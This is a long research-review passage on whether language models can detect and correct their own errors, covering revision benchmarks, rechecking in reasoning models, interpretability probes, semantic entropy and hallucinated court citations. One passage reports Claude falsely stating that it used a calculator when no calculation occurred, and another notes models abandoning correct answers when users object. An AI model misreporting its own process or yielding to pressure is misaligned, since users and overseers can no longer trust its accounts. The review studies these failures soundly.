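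The answer key makes *b* zero, because the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. The key also identifies the wrong answers, so the model doesn't have to. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that picked at random among the options not yet rejected would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds. Guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's initial score to about 88%, close to the reported result.

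Without the answer key, the gains disappeared. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 scored 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the request also mattered. When asked to verify its answer and explain why, GPT-4-Turbo scored within half a point of its initial result on both tests, but did not improve.

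Huang and colleagues also criticized the comparisons in earlier work. When three copies of a model debated an answer, producing nine responses in total, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine separate responses scored 88.2%. The researchers also reran Self-Refine with its original prompts on a constrained writing task, and revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. But the first prompt had described the task poorly. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before revision and 75.1% after it.

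*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, extended this criticism to the wider literature. It found no reliable evidence that models could improve their answers to general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback, except in tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

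Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models have more trouble finding their errors than fixing them. Models can generally revise an answer when given reliable feedback, but they have trouble producing that feedback themselves. Correction worked well when models had reliable outside information, such as the result of running code. It also worked after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), though many of the successful projects used more than 100,000 examples.

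### Tasks that suit a second look

Later experiments produced more favorable results, especially on tasks where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had several models answer questions, then review and revise their answers without tools, an answer key or human feedback. One task was SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is simple. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose answers are much harder to check.

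They published repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing the repaired share by the share of first answers that were wrong gives *f*, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were right gives *b*. The Gemini Pro row combines two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

| Model | SAT accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | HLE accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
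|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and turned almost no correct answers into wrong ones. These results contradict any general claim that language models cannot correct themselves.

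The HLE scores also rose, but for a different reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers. Its score still rose because 89% of its first answers were wrong. If it had started at 50% accuracy with the same two rates, its score would have dropped to about 18%. Some of the corrections must also have been lucky, since a changed answer to a multiple-choice question is sometimes right by chance. Only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant.

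The researchers also ran tests on BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They had two other models rate how easy each type of task was to check and how much reasoning it required. The average gain tended to be larger on tasks rated higher on either measure (the correlations were 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning). Since language models supplied the ratings, these correlations are suggestive at best.

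Revision can also make answers worse when a task has many acceptable ones. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. It evidently treated the request for a review as a request for a different clue. This may also explain why revision spoiled some answers elsewhere, and it resembles the tendency to yield when a user disagrees.

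Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as a majority vote over several answers. Their results therefore show that revising an answer often works better than answering once, but not that it works better than making a fresh attempt.

Some of the most consistent gains come from tasks that involve values or tone. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told a small model, Zephyr-7B, to make its text less toxic. The toxicity fell and then leveled off, on average within six rounds. But the instruction told the model what to aim for, and the baseline had no such instruction, so the model may have been following a new instruction rather than discovering errors. The leveling off isn't evidence of reliability either, because it would happen if the model repaired bad text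 and spoiled good text at any fixed rates.

### Hints from the answer key and a second analysis

A model might fail to correct itself only because it doesn't know which answers are wrong. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, removed this difficulty for eight small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model got a maths or reasoning problem wrong, they gave it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that would help it solve the problem without revealing the answer. The model then tried the problem again with the hint.

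Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points on average. The models retried only the questions they had answered wrong, so they could not change right answers to wrong ones. A model that started at 60% accuracy would gain 4.4 points by correcting 11% of its errors. Some corrections might have occurred without a hint, because models that choose tokens partly at random can give a different answer on a second try.

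Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that cannot repair its reasoning when shown the correct answer is unlikely to do so without it. This is plausible for these small models, but the test also required them to write a useful hint and then follow it. A model might find its mistake and still explain it badly. The researchers also limited the models' output to 2,048 tokens or fewer, which may have cut the reasoning models' output short.

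Longer hints from small models went with smaller gains. Many of these hints contained repeated phrases, irrelevant statements or invented continuations of the problem. Harder problems might produce both longer hints and more failures, so the researchers examined 100 examples of similar difficulty. The long hints were still mostly unhelpful.

*Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called Self-Thought. The model first describes the problem in general terms, including the known quantities, the constraints and the type of solution required, rather than starting by criticizing its answer. It then uses this description to write a new answer.

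The method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 39% to 88% on Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The model corrected 83% of its wrong answers and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 18% and 63% with Self-Refine.

A stronger model, o3-mini, corrected 85% of its wrong answers with Self-Thought and changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. These rates are similar to GPT-4o-mini's, but o3-mini's accuracy rose by only two percentage points because it started at 87%. A method that greatly improves a weak model can therefore do almost nothing for a strong one, even if it corrects errors just as well.

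Self-Thought's gains may come largely from better instructions rather than from error correction. Its second prompt asks for an analysis of the problem, which the first does not. Huang and colleagues' objection to Self-Refine applies here too, since a fair test would include the same request before the first answer. On a word-sorting task, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 55% to 100%, which suggests that the model could already do the task but had lacked a suitable procedure.

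In an extension of the method, a larger model writes the description and a smaller one uses it. The description gives the smaller model outside information, so its gains are not intrinsic self-correction.

### The same mistake from a user and from the model

A model that leaves an error in its answer may be unable to recognize the error, or may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate these cases. The same mistake appears in a user's message in one condition and in the model's own unfinished response in the other. The mistakes ranged from claims such as 1 + 1 = 3 to faulty steps in longer maths solutions.

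He defined the blind spot as the proportional drop in accuracy when the mistake appears as the model's own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its accuracy when the mistake it has to correct is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's mistake and 20% after its own has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. These models could correct many of the mistakes, since they did so when a user made them.

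When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's response, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it. Much of the ability to correct these errors was already there but inactive.

The blind spot probably comes from the models' training examples, which people usually write as polished answers without false starts. In five common sets of training examples, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170 such words. Tsui then fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Few of the examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths problems, so it had apparently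 learned a general habit of reconsidering.

The blind spot doesn't necessarily mean that models favor their own work. A user who submits a wrong answer implicitly invites a comment, whereas a model that has just given an answer has normally finished its turn. The experiment cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, and Tsui limits his claims accordingly.

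The benchmark also cannot measure how many right answers a model would spoil, because every item in it contains an error. A model that changed every answer after "Wait" could do well on it. Adding "Wait" to every response might therefore lower the accuracy of a model that is usually right.

The effect on naturally occurring mistakes is smaller or at least harder to measure. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This is a minimum estimate of the share of errors they had missed despite being able to recognize them. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The 64.5% figure applies to planted mistakes and does not estimate how often models overlook their own errors in ordinary use.

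### Training models to revise

The obvious way to teach a model to revise its answers is to show it many wrong answers followed by corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% on its second, because it corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

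Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and correct solutions made the model more cautious. It changed about 7% of its right answers to wrong ones but still corrected only 11% of its wrong answers, for a net gain of 1.8 points. When the researchers added examples in which a right answer stays the same, the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones but also stopped correcting its mistakes.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The training examples contained mistakes the model had made before training, but as training changed the model, it began to make different mistakes that it had not learned to correct. The model could also succeed more easily in training by writing the best first answer it could and then leaving it unchanged.

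Their alternative, SCoRe, used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The researchers trained the model on its own latest answers. In the first stage, they rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model. This prevented the model from improving only its first answer. In the second stage, they rewarded both answers and added a bonus when the second improved on the first.

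The original model's second answers were 11.2 points less accurate than its first, while the trained model's were 4.4 points more accurate. The headline 15.6-point improvement in self-correction is the difference between these two results. The trained model made its gain without seeing the correct answers during the test, though training had required them. This shows that developers can train intrinsic self-correction to some degree on problems with checkable answers.

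Developers of reasoning models have used a more general approach. They reward a correct final answer and let the model write at any length beforehand, so it can drop an approach, repeat a calculation or revise a conclusion. In Tsui's experiment, reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than a user's. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that planted errors did not disrupt reasoning models.

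### Whether visible rechecking changes answers

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "let me double-check". To find out what this accomplishes, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible final answer, then compared each answer with the next.

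More than 90% of rechecks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A perfect checker would confirm every right answer, so a high share of confirmations isn't in itself a sign of failure. The share of wrong answers that rechecking repairs is a more useful measure. If 75% of a model's first answers were right, a gain of 3 percentage points would mean a net repair of 12% of its errors, which is better than nothing but far from dependable.

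Reasoning seems to help mainly before a model gives its first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first, second or a later possible answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on solutions with six possible answers were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on solutions with one. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections, so the examples of rechecking mostly taught the models to solve problems rather than to correct finished solutions.

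This analysis misses corrections a model makes before it reaches its first possible answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whole solutions from four reasoning models. It separated rechecking, in which a model verifies an earlier result, from rethinking, in which it changes its approach. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up about 40% to 58% of the steps in which the model reflected on its work. About 85% to 95% of rechecks found no error.

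The remaining 5% to 15% could still matter. In a solution with 20 rechecks, they would be one to three corrections, and a single uncorrected slip can ruin a proof. The count also leaves out errors that a model repaired by changing its approach. A recheck that finds no error may have overlooked one. GPT-5 classified the steps, so its mistakes could affect the figures.

Long and colleagues then tried to remove the unnecessary rechecks. They collected a model's past rechecks and labeled each by whether it had found an error. When the model began a new recheck that resembled ones that had found nothing, the software inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut the amount of text by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy. Many rechecks are therefore unnecessary, but this does not mean that rechecking in general is pointless, because the method was designed to keep the useful ones.

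Both groups also found that models rechecked more on easier problems. A dependable checker would concentrate on where errors are likely.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even weaker result for checks made after an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting. The model often started again without identifying why its earlier attempt had failed.

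These findings are compatible with the reasoning models' success on planted errors because the two kinds of error are different. Researchers typically plant a mistake that the model could have avoided. A mistake that remains after a model has reasoned at length is one that the model's earlier checks have missed, and the gap in knowledge or faulty assumption that caused it may also affect the next check. The consistency check on SimpleQA had the same weakness.

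### What carries over to frontier systems

The 2023 results no longer reflect what the strongest models do. When revising its answers to open-ended BBEH tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview made about 0.5% of its right answers wrong and corrected 9% of its wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%. It gained from revision mainly because it rarely changed a right answer. It corrected a smaller share of its wrong answers than the four weaker models in the same test, perhaps because it had already avoided the errors that are easiest to find.

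Reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep a right answer under every review prompt. With Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Game of 24 fell from 85% to 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its right answers on HLE to wrong ones.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and some of the methods would be hard to apply to them. Tsui's main test requires control over the beginning of a model's response, which most commercial systems do not allow. The analyses of rechecking need the full reasoning text, and even that may not include everything that affects the answer. A reasoning model can also correct itself before it is asked to revise, so a low repair rate after the request is weak evidence of how many errors it had already removed.

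The choice of tasks also limits how far these results generalise. Most of the experiments used maths problems, puzzles or multiple-choice questions with known answers. Stav and colleagues excluded long-form writing, summaries and programming. A model that can check whether values satisfy a formula may have no comparable way to check a claim about an obscure person, and if it lacks the relevant fact, rereading its answer won't supply it.

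Small tests also cannot establish that a spoil rate is low enough for revision to help an accurate model. A model that spoils 1% of its right answers has about a 13% chance of spoiling none in a test where it initially gets 200 right. If the model is 99% accurate, that 1% spoil rate would cancel the benefit of revision even if it repaired almost every error.

These experiments show that language models can correct their own errors without outside help on some tasks, and that training improves this ability. But except on problems with easily checked answers, no experiment here found a model that repaired most of its own errors while leaving its right answers alone. In a stronger test, experts would mark the errors in a frontier model's finished work on realistic tasks, and researchers would then count how many of those errors the model repaired and how many correct passages it spoiled. They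 would also need to compare the revised work with a fresh attempt that used the same amount of computation.

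## Evidence from inside the models

When a model gives a wrong answer, there may be no sign inside the model that the answer is doubtful, or there may be a sign that doesn't affect what it writes. The answer can look the same in both cases. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument depends on the first possibility, since they hold that a transformer has no internal state corresponding to ignorance. Researchers can test this claim by recording a model's internal activity as it answers, and by altering that activity.

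### Reading and changing activations

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that developers don't understand most of the strategies that models learn on their own during training, which are encoded in billions of computations for every word. But researchers can see the numbers involved. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

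A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that predicts something from a model's hidden state. To build one for factual errors, researchers label the model's answers as right or wrong, fit the probe on some of the answers and test it on the rest. They often report its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the probe separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly.

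Probes of this kind are several years old. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell with showing that hidden states can predict whether an output is likely to be false, and Burns and colleagues with recovering similar signals without labeled examples. But a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Charles Jin checked for this in his robot-control experiment by changing the meanings of the commands. The probe did not adapt to the new meanings, which suggests that it had been extracting the model's own representation of the robot's position.

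Even a sound probe shows only a correlation. To test cause and effect, researchers find a direction *d* that goes with some property, such as an unfamiliar name, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state *x* while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

If adding a direction to a model's hidden state makes the model abstain, and adding a random direction of the same size does not, the direction influences abstention. Many of these directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each hidden state into a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

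### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this method on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known items and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. One "unknown" feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

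The researchers found these features in the base model, but the same features affected whether the chat version declined to answer. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behavior. The "unknown" feature also weakened the process that later layers use to extract facts about a name.

In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They mapped which features activate or suppress one another as the model produces a particular token. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. They found that the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow a reply. Without the chat format,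 Claude completed the sentence about Batkin with "Pickleball".

This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, but credited Andrej Karpathy with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, so Claude answered even though it could not recall his papers.

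Both groups then changed the features to see what the models would do.

| Model | Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown items | Strengthen the "unknown" feature | Abstained almost every time |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown items | Strengthen the "known" feature | Abstained slightly less often |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unknown items | Remove the "unknown" direction from the weights | Abstained much less often |
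| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" features | Named a seemingly random sport |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Weaken "known answer" features | Sometimes expressed uncertainty |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" features | Did not abstain |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" features | Eventually abstained |

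These results contradict the claim that transformers have no internal state corresponding to ignorance. They are weaker evidence of how much such features matter in ordinary use, because the experiments relied on large changes to the models' internal states. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Anthropic's researchers also needed strong interventions and concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

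### Measuring how much repeated answers differ

Researchers can also estimate uncertainty without access to activations. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and used a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*, and the semantic entropy is

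$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose a model generates ten answers about which game Michael Batkin plays. Six are tennis, in various wordings, three are golf and one is chess. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all had different meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Entropy calculated from exact wordings scored 0.691, because it treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. The models tested, LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, are now old, but the result still shows that a model's probabilities can contain information about its errors that does not appear in any single answer.

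Like the two-answer consistency check, semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that a model repeats every time. If a model answers ten times that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model correctly answered Honolulu ten times. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

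The method can also raise false alarms. When asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The grouping step treated these consistent answers as having different meanings.

### Signals of recall and signals of truth

The Obama example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, who argue that internal signals mostly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. A model that has learned nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago is using a strong association between the two, much as it would for a true statement. (The paper's own example of a true statement is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere.)

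To separate these kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B more than 12,000 factual sentences to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much each model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows how well three detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers.

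| AUROC | LLaMA, unassociated errors | LLaMA, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The detectors worked well on guesses about unfamiliar subjects, but on associated errors the probe was only moderately better than chance and the other two were useless.

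Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but the share ranged from about 1% for subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views to 29% for those with the most. People who ask mainly about well-known subjects will therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be hard to detect from inside the model.

Part of this difference follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated when the model relied on the subject's name as heavily as it does for right answers, so these errors were bound to resemble right answers to some extent. The resemblance also appeared under other interventions, which changed the hidden states directly, but the finding is limited to short factual completions in two small models.

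Internal states may also reflect more than recall. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes two internal signals of whether an answer is true. One depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and is more common for popular subjects, while the other comes from the generated answer itself and is more common for obscure ones. A model could therefore contain evidence that its answer is false even when it lacks the right answer.

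### Hallucination neurons and unfamiliar questions

A useful error signal has to work on questions unlike those used to find it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for one in individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. They found that fewer than 0.1% of neurons in six models were enough to predict many hallucinations. They trained their classifiers on general trivia and tested them on biomedical questions and questions about invented things.

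The classifier often worked on new subjects, but it could also fail badly. For Gemma 3 27B, it correctly classified 84% of trivia answers, 72% of biomedical answers and 96% of answers about invented things. For Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly classified 70% of trivia answers but only 43% of answers about invented things, worse than a classifier built on randomly chosen neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when users objected, and comply with harmful requests. The neurons therefore seem to affect a general tendency to go along with the user, which can produce false answers but doesn't measure whether an answer is true.

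Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated part of this work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their probes again detected hallucinations, with AUROCs for Gemma of 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions from web searches. These figures probably overstate performance in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases.

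Switching off the selected neurons slightly lowered accuracy. Gemma's fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia, and the medical model's fell from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions. If the neurons simply caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. But the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have been abstaining more often, which would fit Gao and colleagues' explanation.

Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across the three sets of questions. Of these, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons they had not selected, and none was selected for all three sets. The information seems to be spread across many neurons, and the selection method picks a few of them somewhat arbitrarily.

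Other work finds that probes transfer unevenly. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on the final hidden state, and it performed worse on types of question missing from its training data. Hadas Orgad of the Technion found that error signals change with how a model encodes its knowledge, which makes a universal detector hard to build, according to Communications of the ACM. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) reports that such signals don't transfer to every task.

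*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000 for probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These scores come from held-out parts of the benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how well the probes would work on new subjects. A probe can also score perfectly by detecting differences in style between the true and false items.

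A successful probe doesn't establish that the model that wrote an answer had information about the error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected hallucinations from the hidden states of a different model, called an observer. It tested whether answers were grounded in supplied documents, which a second model can judge by comparing the texts. The probe scored 0.894 when the researchers pooled all tasks, but 0.859 when they averaged its scores on separate tasks. Some of the pooled score came from differences in how often hallucinations occur in each kind of task.

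### From a signal to a decision

The best evidence that models use information about their own uncertainty comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They made 1,000 SimpleQA questions multiple-choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen. They measured each model's confidence in its chosen answer from the probabilities it gave the options, and by separately asking it to rate its certainty. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain.

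Models abstained more often when their earlier confidence was low. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the alternative explanations the researchers tested. Adding a high-confidence direction to Gemma's hidden states made it abstain less often, and adding the opposite direction made it abstain more often. The researchers built this direction only from questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so it did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

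However, the researchers chose those questions by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the abstain option. The direction may therefore represent the choice to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The prompt also urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The analysis left out Llama 3.1 70B, which abstained on only 4% of questions under the same prompt. Internal confidence can control abstention in some models, but people rarely ask questions this way.

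Other experiments found an internal warning signal that had too little effect on what the model wrote. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an item, it favored "Yes" even for unknown items, although it had an internal "unknown" feature for them. They also examined questions that a related model, Gemma 2B, had answered instead of declining. The activation of a feature linked to missing information, measured before each answer, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

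Anthropic's study also bears on the claim that a single process produces true and false output. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could trace a real calculation. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any calculation and called this "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense. Claude produced both answers token by token, but the computations behind them differed. The researchers cautioned that their method could have missed part of the calculation.

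Training can strengthen the link between a signal and a decision, but only where the signal is clear. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions on which it made unassociated errors and to keep its right answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those where it would have made an unassociated error, but only 28% of those where it would have made an associated one. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions where it would have made that kind of error.

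These experiments can't show how often a current product will fail to detect its own errors. Most of those that read or changed activations used open models with no more than 70 billion parameters, because outside researchers generally can't access the internals of commercial ones. They also relied mainly on short factual questions, so they don't show whether a model has a comparable signal for a faulty step in a long argument. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since a different probe might find it.

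## Errors recorded in deployed use

When people use a language model for real work, they have a chance to catch the errors it misses. Court decisions and audits of published papers therefore record errors that got past both the model and its user. These records are counts, not rates, and a count depends on four things: the number of documents that people write with AI (*N*), the share of drafts that contain a serious error (*e*), the share of those drafts that the writer fixes (*c*), and the share of the rest that somebody notices and records (*d*). The number of recorded cases is

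$$R = N \times e \times (1-c) \times d$$

Suppose people prepare 100,000 court filings with AI, and 5% of the drafts cite an invented case. If the writers fix 90% of those drafts and courts record a fifth of the rest, the record will contain 100 filings. It will still contain 100 if use doubles while models become half as likely to invent a case. If writers become careless and fix only 80%, it will contain 200, although the models are no worse.

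### Invented material in court filings

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether they were a real problem for courts. It listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, typically a fake citation. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin says he makes exceptions for some decisions that mention unconfirmed AI use. Many courts only issued a warning or asked for an explanation.

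Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. Courts issued about 90% of them in 2025. The later totals in the table come from the database, American Legal Blogger (2026), the legal-data company Vaquill AI, and Robert's article. The last column is calculated from these totals.

| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Average added per day since the previous date |
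|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | 712 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| June 9, 2026 | 1,598 | 6.2 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 4.8 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The June total of 1,598 is worldwide. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a US count of 1,058 at the start of that month. Counts from the two main American legal research services were lower. By June 5, Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions, and Westlaw had attached its own to 797. The largest US count that week was a third higher than the smallest.

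Vaquill AI downloaded the database in October and found 1,492 US cases, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) says he was naive to hope in 2023 that publicity about the first such case would deter other lawyers.

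However, the quarterly figures have fallen during 2026. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Part of this fall may be due to delay, because decisions can take months to reach Charlotin. The four figures add up to 1,390, so if they are worldwide, 944 decisions in the database date from before 2026. The database had only about 712 at the end of 2025, so more than 200 of these older decisions must have been added later. The latest quarters will probably grow too, but the slower pace of additions since June suggests that the decline is at least partly real.

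Charlotin credits better models and tools. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for courts, saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." He offers an automated citation checker, so any commercial motive would favour the opposite conclusion.

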